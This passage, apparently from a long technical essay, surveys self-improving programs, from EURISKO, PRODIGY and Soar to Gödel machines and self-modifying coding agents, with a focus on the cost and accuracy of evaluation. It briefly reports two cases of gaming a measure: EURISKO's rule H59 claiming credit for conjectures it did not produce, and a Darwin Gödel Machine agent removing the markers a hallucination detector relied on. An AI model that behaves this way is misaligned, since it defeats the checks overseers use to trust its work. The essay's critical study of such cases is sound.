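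### The cost of judging a rule, and rule H59

Testing a rule takes more effort than testing a concept, about ten times as much by Lenat's estimate, because it might involve creating and testing a dozen concepts. If testing a fleet-design rule took a dozen battles, 1,300 hours would be enough to test between about 217 and 3,250 rules. By the formula for chess matches, a dozen battles can reliably detect only a rule that raises the share of wins from 50% to about 90%. The best Traveller designs won so easily that a test this crude could find them, but detecting smaller improvements would have taken many more battles.

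With a faster computer, EURISKO could have run those extra battles, but they would not have solved the problem with H59, one of the first rules EURISKO wrote. H59 quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum, and Lenat's team was excited but could not see what made it so good. They monitored it closely and found that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and so received a share of the credit for conjectures it had done nothing to produce.

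H59 is an early example of gaming the measure. Its score was biased, and running EURISKO for longer would have strengthened the false evidence in H59's favour, since every good conjecture was another chance for it to receive undeserved credit. A search that makes random changes and keeps those that score well can find a trick like this without understanding its scoring system.

Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules had full access to the program's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually created a small core of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Fishtest similarly counts wins on a server that is not part of the chess program under test. Such protection keeps a rule from altering the code that scores it, but it can't ensure that the score measures the right thing.

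Another mistake corrected itself by luck. During an experiment that Lenat called daring but ill-advised, EURISKO produced a rule that all machine-written rules were bad and should be removed. That rule was one of the first that EURISKO selected for deletion.

### Lenat's case for representation

Lenat thought AM had succeeded because simple mathematical ideas happen to be very short in LISP, and he didn't think evaluation was the main problem. For example, AM defined a set of sets in a few lines of code, which required that something be a set and that all its members be sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM could make changes like this without understanding mathematics, and a large share of its early changes produced something useful.

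Short definitions also make a blind search much easier. If code is written with 20 symbols, there are 8,000 possible pieces that are three symbols long, but about 10^78 that are 60 symbols long. As AM combined its discoveries into more complicated ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the hit rate fell.

Rules were even harder to change successfully. At first, Lenat wrote each rule with one block of code for its conditions and another for its actions. Some blocks were over a page long, and changing one at random nearly always ruined it. Over about six years, he divided them into smaller pieces with separate slots. For instance, many rules printed a message just before they finished, so he created a slot for final messages and moved that code into it. Eventually no general slots for conditions or actions remained, and the average piece of code had shrunk from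 60 lines to 3. Lenat reported that a high percentage of the edits were successful again. EURISKO also learned to add its own slots, about one for every seven new rules.

This is good evidence that representation affects the hit rate, and EURISKO's work on its own code supports the same conclusion. It succeeded in changing LISP functions only when Lenat had divided them into slots. A simulation of evolving animals made almost no progress with random mutations, but progressed rapidly once rules guided them. The rules changed related features together, so an animal might develop thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. The test of which animals survived was reliable, but it was not much use until the program started proposing better animals.

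However, Lenat did not report a controlled test of the new notation, and he was improving the rest of EURISKO during the same six years, so the notation may not account for all of the improvement. The notation also made rules easier to evaluate. EURISKO had rough estimates of what the code in each slot should do and how long it should take, such as about ten seconds to define a new concept. It could therefore detect a faulty rule without waiting to see whether the rule led to any discoveries. Lenat reports that it often detected rules whose quick relevance test had become slower than the full test.

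From this experience, Lenat drew up a list of conditions for successful discovery programs, including a suitable notation, a way to run experiments and a subject that people had not explored thoroughly. He used the list to explain why AM and EURISKO had succeeded or failed. He admitted that this was circular, because he had derived the conditions from the same programs. He wrote that only further work with EURISKO, in new subjects and in greater depth in the existing ones, could test the conditions.

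### Ritchie and Hanna, Haase, and the missing experiments

Other researchers doubted that anyone could tell from Lenat's reports why his programs had worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that AI researchers too often built large, impressive programs without making their theoretical content clear. They used AM as their example because it performed impressively but its techniques were obscure. This makes it hard to choose between explanations of AM's decline, since a description that leaves out important details of the program may also leave out the cause.

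Kenneth Haase of MIT rebuilt the system. The first version of his program, called CYRANO, reproduced about half of AM's reported results. In 1986 Haase concluded that Lenat's account of representation was correct but incomplete. A discovery program also has to express its new concepts in a form it can use to make further discoveries, which AM sometimes failed to do.

Haase's main example was how AM arrived at numbers. After AM found a test for whether two lists had the same length, a procedure called CANONIZE searched for a standard form in which lists of the same length would be identical. It replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, so any list of three items became T, T, T. Lenat recognised these strings of Ts as numbers and named them as such. AM never recorded the more general idea that it was dividing lists into groups by length.

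Haase points out that CANONIZE was designed to recognise only a few simple ways of altering lists, such as adding, deleting or reordering items. It could do nothing more with the numbers it had produced, so AM used it only once. Haase wanted CYRANO to create the groups themselves, such as the class of all lists with five items, and to treat each group as a concept. The same procedure could then in principle divide numbers into groups, such as those that leave the same remainder when divided by 7.

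Haase's account suggests that a faster computer would not have helped AM much, since running CANONIZE a thousand times as often would not have given AM anything new to work on. It also suggests that finding the early concepts was not the hard part. Haase calculated that multiplication was only one step from AM's starting point and the idea of divisors only five, so an exhaustive search would have found both eventually. AM's intermediate concepts helped by focusing the search and marking these results as interesting.

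CYRANO did not solve that problem either. By 1987 it had several ways to generate new abstractions, but Haase wrote that the work had not advanced far enough to show how to discard the bad ones. One simple test applied a proposed way of grouping things to a random sample and rejected it if the groups were too large to distinguish much. This would remove some useless concepts, but a way of grouping things can pass the test and still be uninteresting.

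Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, counts three successive explanations Lenat gave for why AM and EURISKO stalled. Lenat first blamed AM's inability to write new rules, then representation, and finally, in a 1987 paper with Edward Feigenbaum, a lack of common-sense knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum explicitly rejected both a shortage of computing time and the need to learn new representations as the ultimate limit. Lenat was already working on CYC, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and in *When Will Machines Learn?* he called the lack of such a knowledge base the major bottleneck in automated learning.

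Dietterich objected that nobody had tested any of the three explanations with careful experiments, and proposed a fourth. AM's ways of combining concepts might have produced so many interesting results that it needed neither good rules nor a good notation. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had already found some evidence for this. He had written a set of operations that rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and several other functions by brute force, without editing the code of the starting concepts. Shen's results weaken the case that LISP was responsible for AM's early success, but they are less useful for explaining why it stopped. People already knew that addition and logarithms were worth finding, whereas a program exploring an unfamiliar subject would have to pick out the useful results for itself.

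## Measuring whether learned control rules help a problem solver

PRODIGY and Soar, two problem-solving programs from the 1980s with roots at Carnegie Mellon University, also wrote rules for themselves. Their rules were usually meant to solve familiar kinds of problems faster, a narrower purpose than that of EURISKO's rules. Anyone could check for a speedup by timing the program, whereas EURISKO's Worth scores depended partly on Lenat's opinion.

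### How PRODIGY and Soar learned rules

PRODIGY was a planner that took a starting situation, a goal and descriptions of the possible actions, and searched for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal. Suppose a robot arm can lift one block at a time and has to build a tower with A on B and B on C. If PRODIGY puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B. PRODIGY could prove from the action descriptions why this choice was bad. It then dropped every detail the proof did not need, such as the names of the blocks, and kept the rest as a control rule: to get X on Y and Y on Z, start with Y on Z.

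Researchers call this explanation-based learning. Each rule follows logically from the descriptions of the actions, so it is correct whenever they are.

Soar's designers hoped it would eventually be capable of general intelligence. It learned only by "chunking" (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990, *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*). When Soar's existing knowledge did not determine its next step, it set up and solved a smaller problem. It then stored a rule, or chunk, that linked the relevant features of the situation to the result, so it could skip the smaller problem next time.

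### When a correct rule makes a solver slower

A program can follow a rule only if it notices that the rule applies, so it has to compare its rules with the current situation at every step. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, pointed out that the total benefit of using such rules must outweigh the total cost of checking whether they apply. A correct rule can fail this test, just as a SAT solver's learned clauses can slow it down. Steven Minton, who developed PRODIGY's learning method, named this the utility problem and gave a formula for a rule's value:

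utility = (average time saved per use × frequency of use) − average matching cost

Suppose a correct rule takes 5 milliseconds to match on every step, applies on 1% of steps, and saves 200 milliseconds when it applies. It saves an average of 2 milliseconds per step, so using it makes the solver 3 milliseconds slower per step. Matching a thousand rules like this would take five seconds per step, or less if the solver could reuse some of the matching work across rules.

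The rule would slow the solver down even on a faster computer. On a machine a thousand times as fast, the rule would add 5 microseconds to each step and save only 2. The extra speed might still help indirectly, by letting the solver attempt harder problems in which avoiding a dead end saves more time.

### Minton's experiments with PRODIGY

PRODIGY used the one problem that had produced a rule to estimate how much time the rule would save. It then measured the time spent matching the rule while solving other problems, and deleted the rule if the total matching time exceeded the total estimated savings. It also simplified the conditions of its rules to make them quicker to match. According to *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's book of the same name, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated.

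Minton tested PRODIGY on several hundred randomly generated problems about stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. The filtered rules made PRODIGY two to three times as fast, close to what hand-written rules achieved. Minton also found that the filtering and the simplification were each critical to PRODIGY's performance.

*Statistical Methods for Analyzing Speedup Learning Experiments* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 1994) gives total times for about 100 of Minton's problems in each domain, with a limit of 150 seconds per problem. The table shows the totals in seconds, with the number of unsolved problems in brackets. The STATIC program wrote control rules by analysing the description of a domain instead of learning from solved problems.

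| Source of control rules | Blocks | Robot | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,182 (12) | 4,347 (18) | 4,391 (23) |
| PRODIGY, after filtering | 139 (0) | 292 (0) | 1,262 (6) |
| STATIC | 47 (0) | 226 (0) | 685 (1) |
| People | 46 (0) | 193 (0) | 948 (4) |

PRODIGY's rules cut the total time for the blocks problems by a factor of about 16, far more than the factor of two or three in Minton's results. Most of the reduction came from the 12 problems that PRODIGY could not solve without rules, which took up 1,800 of the 2,182 seconds it spent without them. The other problems took 382 seconds without rules and at most 139 with them, so the rules sped those up by a factor of at least 2.7.

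The time limit can reverse the result. Alberto Segre and colleagues had given a hypothetical example with five problems. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, learning appears to increase the total time from 2,500 seconds to 2,975. With a limit of 3,000 seconds, it reduces the total from 4,500 to 3,613, because the hardest problem takes over 3,000 seconds without learning and 1,078 with it. To avoid this bias, Etzioni and Etzioni designed tests that count a problem as evidence against learning if the solver runs out of time both with and without the rules. Most, but not all, of the speedups they examined were still statistically significant.

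### COMPOSER and PALO

Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, reported that even with PRODIGY's filter, learning could make the planner up to ten times slower. They identified two faults in the filter. One was that it estimated each rule's savings from a single problem. If that problem was unusual, the estimate was biased, and solving more problems did not correct the bias.

PRODIGY's other fault was ignoring overlaps between rules. Suppose two rules steer the planner away from the same dead end. Avoiding it saves 200 milliseconds on 1% of steps, an average of 2 milliseconds per step, and each rule takes 1.5 milliseconds per step to match. Each rule looks worth keeping on its own because it saves a net half millisecond per step. But the planner can avoid the dead end only once, so the two rules together still save only 2 milliseconds per step, while matching them takes 3.

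Gratch and DeJong's program, COMPOSER, used PRODIGY's method of proposing rules but replaced the filter:

1. COMPOSER takes a practice problem drawn at random from the kind the planner will face, and solves it using only the rules it has already accepted.
2. It matches the candidate rules at each step but does not follow their advice.
3. It works out which parts of the search each candidate would have avoided, adds up the time spent on them, and subtracts the time spent matching that candidate.
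4. It averages these net savings over all the problems so far. It rejects candidates with a clearly negative average and, if any are clearly positive, accepts the best one.
5. After accepting a rule, it discards its statistics on the remaining candidates, because the new rule may have changed their value.

With the two overlapping rules, COMPOSER would accept one and then find that the other no longer saved anything.

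The second and third steps greatly reduce the computing needed to judge the rules. Testing 30 candidates separately would mean solving each problem 31 times, once without any of them and once with each. COMPOSER gets all 30 measurements from one run. This works only for rules that remove options. A rule that changes the order in which the planner tries things could lead it to options the original search never explored, so there would be no record of how long they took. Gratch and DeJong had to switch off such rules in two of their three test domains.

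COMPOSER used a 90% confidence level, so a candidate's average saving had to be more than about 1.64 standard errors from zero. The error rate is approximate and applies to each decision separately, so mistakes can accumulate as COMPOSER accepts more rules.

PALO, a similar method by Russell Greiner and colleagues, has a stronger guarantee. The user chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. *A Statistical Approach to Solving the EBL Utility Problem*, by Greiner and Jurisica, explains that PALO then has a probability of at least 1 − δ of producing a program whose expected performance is within ε of a local optimum. A local optimum is a program that no single available change would improve, though a combination of changes still might.

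That guarantee requires many more practice problems. In Gratch and DeJong's version of PALO, the total saving from a rule over n problems had to exceed

λ × √(2n × ln(C × s² × π² / 3δ))

where λ is the most time a rule could save on one problem, C is the maximum number of candidates, and s is one more than the number of rules already accepted. In a domain called AB-WORLD, λ was 15 seconds, C was 30 and δ was 0.1. To be accepted as the first rule after 100 problems, a candidate would therefore have to save an average of about 5.6 seconds per problem, when even the slowest problem took only 15. If a rule's savings had a standard deviation of 2 seconds, COMPOSER would accept it after 100 problems with an average saving of only 0.33 seconds.

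Gratch and DeJong compared the methods in three domains, using 100 practice problems and 100 test problems, and repeated the comparison eight times with new problems. No other method did better than COMPOSER in any domain in this comparison. PALO accepted no rules within 100 problems, so they gave it a separate run with up to 10,000. It accepted its first rule after more than 1,000 problems in one domain and more than 6,000 in another. In AB-WORLD, PALO did better than COMPOSER with that one rule.

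Neither method compares the benefit of a rule with the time spent testing it. If a test takes 6,000 problems and the rule then saves 5% of the solving time, the planner must solve about 120,000 more problems of similar difficulty to make up the time spent on the test, unless the solutions to the practice problems were needed anyway.

Both methods also assume that future problems will come from the same distribution as the practice problems. Greiner and Jurisica note that a change can speed up a program on one set of problems and slow it down on another. If a factory starts making different products, a rule that passed the test on its old schedules may slow the program down on the new ones.

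### Expensive chunks and faster matching in Soar

In Soar, matching even a single rule could take a lot of computation. Suppose a chunk applies when there is a chain of adjacent rooms starting at the robot's current position. If every room has ten neighbours, there are 1,000 possible three-step chains, and each further step multiplies the number by ten.

Tambe and colleagues proposed restricting the language in which Soar wrote its rules. In one version, each attribute of an object can have only one value. A room can have a northern neighbour, for example, but not a list of neighbours, so a condition about the room to the north leaves only one possibility to check. However, some tasks need many more rules in the restricted language, and Soar may have to learn many chunks to cover what one general chunk covered before.

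Large numbers of rules can still slow a program down, even when each rule takes little time to match. Soar used a matching method called Rete, which stores partial matches from one step to the next and lets rules with the same opening conditions share work. (*CORGI* (2025) reports that the vast majority of such rule-based systems still use some version of it.) In *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (1995), Doorenbos had seven Soar programs learn at least 100,000 rules each and found that Rete's matching time grew in proportion to the number of rules.

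Much of the extra work was pointless because Rete kept checking new information against empty lists of partial matches. Doorenbos's improved version, Rete/UL, disconnects the parts of the matching network that have nothing to combine and reconnects them when they do. With 100,000 rules, it was about a hundred times as fast as Rete at matching. The table shows how many seconds each program took to solve its test problems before and after learning.

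| Program | Rete, before | Rete, after | Rete/UL, before | Rete/UL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler | 805 | 1,641 | 756 | 175 |
| Dispatcher | 2,330 | 3,253 | 1,950 | 574 |
| Merle | 1,256 | 13,278 | 959 | 624 |
| Sched | 343 | 5,531 | 276 | 214 |
| Radar | 41 | 1,614 | 32 | 153 |
| SCA-Fixed | 55 | 2,678 | 55 | 67 |
| SCA-Random | 57 | 2,254 | 55 | 113 |

With Rete, learning slowed all seven programs by factors of 1.4 to 49. With Rete/UL, it sped up the first four, which learned in order to save time, by factors of 1.3 to 4.3. The other three learned to classify things more accurately, so a small slowdown was acceptable. Assembler was tested on problems it had already practised on, because its purpose was to assemble many identical circuit boards.

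Rete/UL improved these results without any test of which rules were worth keeping. In the earlier example, cutting the matching time from 5 milliseconds to 0.05 would turn a loss of 3 milliseconds per step into a gain of 1.95. Faster matching therefore raises the hit rate, which makes the accuracy of the filter less important. Some rules may still be too slow for any matcher, because matching even one rule is NP-hard if the rule language is expressive enough.

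### Why the improvement did not continue

By 1992, COMPOSER could make reliable program-level judgements about speed using about 100 practice problems. This did not lead to sustained self-improvement, probably in large part because of the kind of learning involved. Zito-Wolf points out that explanation-based learning can only add knowledge that the program's existing knowledge already implies. PRODIGY's rules could keep it from exploring dead ends, but once they had removed most of the wasted search, there was little left to gain.

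The rules PRODIGY learned changed how it searched for plans, but not how it proposed new rules. It could therefore get through its practice problems faster without proposing better rules afterwards. People also helped it learn by supplying ways to simplify the rules in each domain and by putting the easier practice problems first.

Users might also want more than speed. Tambe and Rosenbloom's *On the Masking Effect* describes how a learned rule can provide one solution and so keep the program from finding a better one. For example, a route planner may keep using a stored route when a fresh search would have found a shorter one. A test that measures only planning time would count the learned rule as a success.

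The quality of the proposed rules seems to have mattered at least as much as the filter. STATIC's rules beat PRODIGY's in all three of Minton's domains. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, a 1990 paper by STATIC's creator, Oren Etzioni, traced PRODIGY's successes to nonrecursive explanations, which never use one fact to explain another of the same kind. Gratch and DeJong tested this idea by accepting only the nonrecursive rules that PRODIGY proposed. This did worse than every other method in all three of their domains. They concluded that STATIC's advantage came partly from proposing different rules.

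In the third domain, BIN-WORLD, none of the rules that PRODIGY proposed seemed to help. COMPOSER accepted none of them, and PALO had still accepted none after 10,000 problems. A faster computer could have tested the same rules on millions more problems, but the planner needed better rules.

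## The Gödel machine and coding agents that test their own changes

COMPOSER and PALO used statistics to decide which rules to keep, so either could accept a bad rule by chance. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. The design is theoretical. More recent systems also rewrite their own code, but they use tests instead of proofs.

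### What a Gödel machine has to prove

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, such as controlling a robot, and a second program that searches for proofs. It also stores a set of axioms in formal logic. Besides the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, these describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the contents of memory
- what the memory contained at the start, including the machine's own code
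- what the designers know about the environment, which may be no more than a range of possibilities
- the rewards and costs of different events, and the utility function that the machine should maximise

The standard utility function is the expected total reward from the present time t until the end of the machine's life at time T:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

The search produces new programs together with proofs about them. It succeeds when the last line of a proof has this form:

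u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep running the old program at time t)

The machine then switches to the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. It may also change the utility function, but only if the machine has proved that the change is better according to the old utility function.

Whether a rewrite will help over the machine's whole lifetime is a program-level judgement, but checking a proof that it will help is a task-level judgement, which a computer can make quickly. Schmidhuber wanted proofs because the machine has only one lifetime, and testing a new program long enough to measure its lifetime reward would use all of it. Stockfish's developers don't have this problem because they can always play more games to test a change.

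The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of continuing to search, since a machine that keeps running the old program may find a better rewrite later. If waiting had the higher expected utility, the inequality would be false, and the machine could not prove it from true axioms. This is the basis of Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, under which any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it has higher utility than waiting for the search to produce another. PALO, by comparison, is guaranteed only to get close to a local optimum.

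The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself, or that it will end up with the best possible program. It also depends on the axioms, because if they describe the environment incorrectly, a valid proof can lead to a harmful change. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must miss some useful rewrites however much computing power it has.

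### Why useful proofs are out of reach

Some improvements should be easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The machine only needs to show whether its utility is higher with or without the change, not calculate either value, and the time needed to make the change is negligible over a long lifetime.

Finding the first proof may still take far too long. The initial searcher runs every short program that could write a proof, and gives each one a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. Suppose these programs use 10 different instructions, and the one that writes the proof is 30 instructions long and runs for 1,000 steps. That program gets about one in every 10^30 steps, so the search takes about 10^33 steps. A computer that performed 10^18 steps per second would need about 32 million years. As with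 resolution provers, a much faster computer would help very little.

Schmidhuber proved that this search has the best possible order of complexity, but order of complexity leaves out constant factors, even ones as large as 10^30. A Gödel machine could in principle remove such a factor by rewriting its searcher, but it would have to find the first useful rewrite with the original, slow searcher.

With modern AI systems, a more basic obstacle is the difficulty of proving that a change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, a language model that can read, write and run code. Whether another tool for running tests helps the agent depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. To prove that the tool helps, a machine would have to deduce how a model with billions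 of parameters will behave on tasks it has never seen. A Gödel machine's evaluation is as reliable as its axioms, but nobody could carry it out for changes like this one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic tests. Its agents rewrite their own code, which gives a language model instructions and tools, whereas SATLUTION's agents rewrote SAT solvers. The model itself never changes. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another that could only view or overwrite whole files.

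The main experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems that users had reported in open-source Python projects, and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. The system repeated this loop 80 times:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and suggests one general improvement.
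3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts some of the benchmark tasks.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The agents could not change the tests, the archive or the way the system chose parents. The chance of choosing an agent was proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c)

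where the score is the share of tasks solved and c is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has nine working children is therefore about as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20% and has none.

This makes the search more tolerant of errors in the scores. When Fishtest wrongly rejects a change, the change is lost unless somebody submits it again. In the archive, an agent that scores too low by chance can still become a parent later. An agent that scores too high by chance wastes some attempts but doesn't replace any other agent. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored below their own parents.

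Testing was the main expense. Each new agent first attempted 10 tasks, to show that it could still edit code. If it passed, it attempted 50 more. If it then solved over 40% of the 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive, it attempted another 140. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, or nearly $6 per task. The whole run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Only about 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code. If they all went on to 60 tasks, those tests cost about $14,000, nearly two-thirds of the total.

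### How accurate the tests were

If an agent solves a share p of all tasks, its score on n of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At a 50% success rate, this is 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 points on 200. An agent that can solve half of all tasks would therefore score below 43.5% or above 56.5% on 60 tasks about a third of the time. Testing every agent on the same tasks removes some of the noise from comparisons, as does having two versions of Stockfish play the same openings, but the model's answers also varied from one attempt to the next.

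The formula for chess matches gives a rough idea of how small an improvement such tests can detect. If a developer already knows that the old agent solves exactly 50% of tasks, reliably detecting an improvement of 10 percentage points takes 196 tests, so the 200-task stage was about large enough. Detecting an improvement of 5 points takes 784 tests, which would cost about $4,600 at the SWE-bench price, and detecting an improvement of one point takes 19,600 tests, which would cost about $114,000. The search could afford to find only large improvements, but many were available because the starting agent was simple. As with Stockfish, the tests would become more expensive as the agents got better.

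Cheaper tasks help with this. Running 60 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 programming exercises in several languages, cost about $5 with OpenAI's small model o3-mini. At that price, 19,600 tests would cost about $1,600. However, each exercise would be run about 87 times, and this repetition would not remove any bias if other programming tasks differ from Polyglot's.

Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%, an increase far too large to be noise. The best open-source agent designed by people, using the same model, solved 51% of the same 200 tasks. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on a sample of 50 exercises, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that scored well by luck, and some changes may also have suited the 50 exercises better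 than the rest of the benchmark.

The most productive changes were simple. One let the agent view part of a file, and another let it replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. Others made it try again if its solution was empty or changed only the project's test files, or made it generate several solutions and have a model choose between them. Extra attempts cost money, and Zhang and colleagues report that the better agents were more expensive to run than the first one. The benchmark counted solved tasks, and its score did not include that cost.

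In a side experiment meant to stop the model from inventing the output of tools it had not run, one agent removed the markers that the detector relied on. Like H59, it raised its score without solving the problem.

### Which parts of the loop mattered

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system. The table shows the best score each version reached on the sampled tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
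|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad change weakened every later agent. When the first agent made every change, only 32.5% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. This suggests that as the agents in the full system got better at coding, they also got better at changing themselves. PRODIGY's rules did not make it better at proposing new rules.

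These comparisons are less precise than they appear in the table. Even with 200 tasks for each version, the 11-point gap between the full system and the version with a fixed first agent would have a standard error of about 5 points from the tests alone. Results can also vary between runs of the same system, although three runs of the full version on Polyglot were fairly consistent, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system also cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench, while the versions with no archive or a fixed first agent cost about $10,000 each.

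The changes also helped with other language models and on another benchmark. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19% on 200 SWE-bench tasks and the best agent scored 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23% and 33%. The agent from the SWE-bench run had not been tested on Polyglot during its development, but its changes raised the score there from 14.2% to 28.9%, nearly as high as that of the agent developed on Polyglot.

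The changes from the Polyglot run transferred much less well. They raised the SWE-bench score from 20% to 24.5%, a gain of about one standard error. On Polyglot itself, they more than doubled o3-mini's score but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues present these results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but each Claude model's gain is only about three exercises out of 225. The changes may mostly work around weaknesses particular to o3-mini.

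### The mismatch between score and further improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. But a change might raise the score and make the code harder to modify, or add a tool that helps with later changes without raising the score. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's score only weakly predicted how good its descendants would become.

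Their alternative judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. They define an agent's "clade-metaproductivity" as the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. Nobody knows that value during the search, so their system estimates it with a simple ratio:

estimate = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

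Suppose agent A passes 30 tests out of 60, and its children pass 10 out of 40. Agent B passes 24 out of 60, and its children pass 24 out of 40. A's own score is 50%, higher than B's 40%. But the estimate pools each agent's results with its children's, which gives 40% for A and 48% for B, so the system is more likely to build on B. Pooling also makes better use of the tests, since each result counts towards the estimate for every ancestor of the agent tested.

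Wang and colleagues proved that a system that knew every agent's true clade-metaproductivity could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine. The result depends on several simplifying assumptions, including that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that only the final agent's score matters. The Huxley-Gödel Machine only estimates clade-metaproductivity, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

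To measure the mismatch, Wang and colleagues ran three systems. For every agent produced, they compared the number the system had used to choose parents with the best average score among that agent's descendants. When they assessed their own estimate, they left out the branch containing the best descendant, so that the estimate did not include the results it was meant to predict. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests. SICA is an earlier self-improving coding agent by Robeyns and colleagues.

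| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A correlation of 0.285 means that an agent's score accounted for only about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's score. Some of this weakness must be due to noise, because scores based on 60 or fewer tasks would predict imperfectly even if an agent's true coding ability fully determined how good its descendants became. The three systems also produced different sets of agents, and on SWE-bench the new estimate has only a small advantage without weighting.

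The cause matters because extra computing power could reduce noise through repeated tests, but it would not help if coding ability is a poor guide to an agent's capacity for further improvement. Testing an agent's descendants measures that capacity more directly, but it takes longer because the system must produce them first.

### What the Huxley-Gödel Machine saved

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also runs fewer tests per agent on average. It tests agents one task at a time and favours those that look promising, so it can stop testing a bad agent early. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. With 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents with an average of 15 tests each, compared with 13 agents if each were given 60 tests.

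Wang and colleagues started both systems from the same agent and gave each 800 tests. On a sample of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent scored 40%, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, a difference of two tasks between the two systems. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 20.3% and the two systems reached 27.1% and 30.5%, respectively. The differences between the two systems are well within the range expected from chance.

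The savings in computing were larger. On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2.4-fold reduction. On Polyglot, it used 347, compared with 2,385, a 6.9-fold reduction. Both systems ran 800 tests, so the savings didn't come from running fewer. Part of the savings came from running tests and code changes in parallel, so that processors spent less time waiting.

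A larger run used 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench tasks and started from a better agent. The agent's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Most of the gain carried over to 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, where the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved one fewer of those 207 tasks with the same language model, scoring 39.6%.

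### Cheaper tests and better use of them

By 2026, evaluation was the bottleneck. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) measured the resources used by each step of their system, SIFT.

| Step | Cost | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one change | $0.12 | 0.186 |
| Comparing two agents with a model as judge | $0.044 | 0.0042 |
| Testing an agent on 50 Polyglot exercises | $6.00 | 2.6 |

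Testing a change cost 50 times as much as writing it. SIFT therefore uses a language model as a judge to compare the code of two agents and pick the one that looks better, without seeing any of the exercises. Up to ten comparisons per new agent cost about $0.44. SIFT combines the results with a formula much like the one behind Elo ratings. It gives each agent i a strength θᵢ, so that the judge picks agent i over agent j with probability θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ). SIFT then uses both the judge's ranking and the test scores to choose which agents to build on, and tests the most promising agents first.

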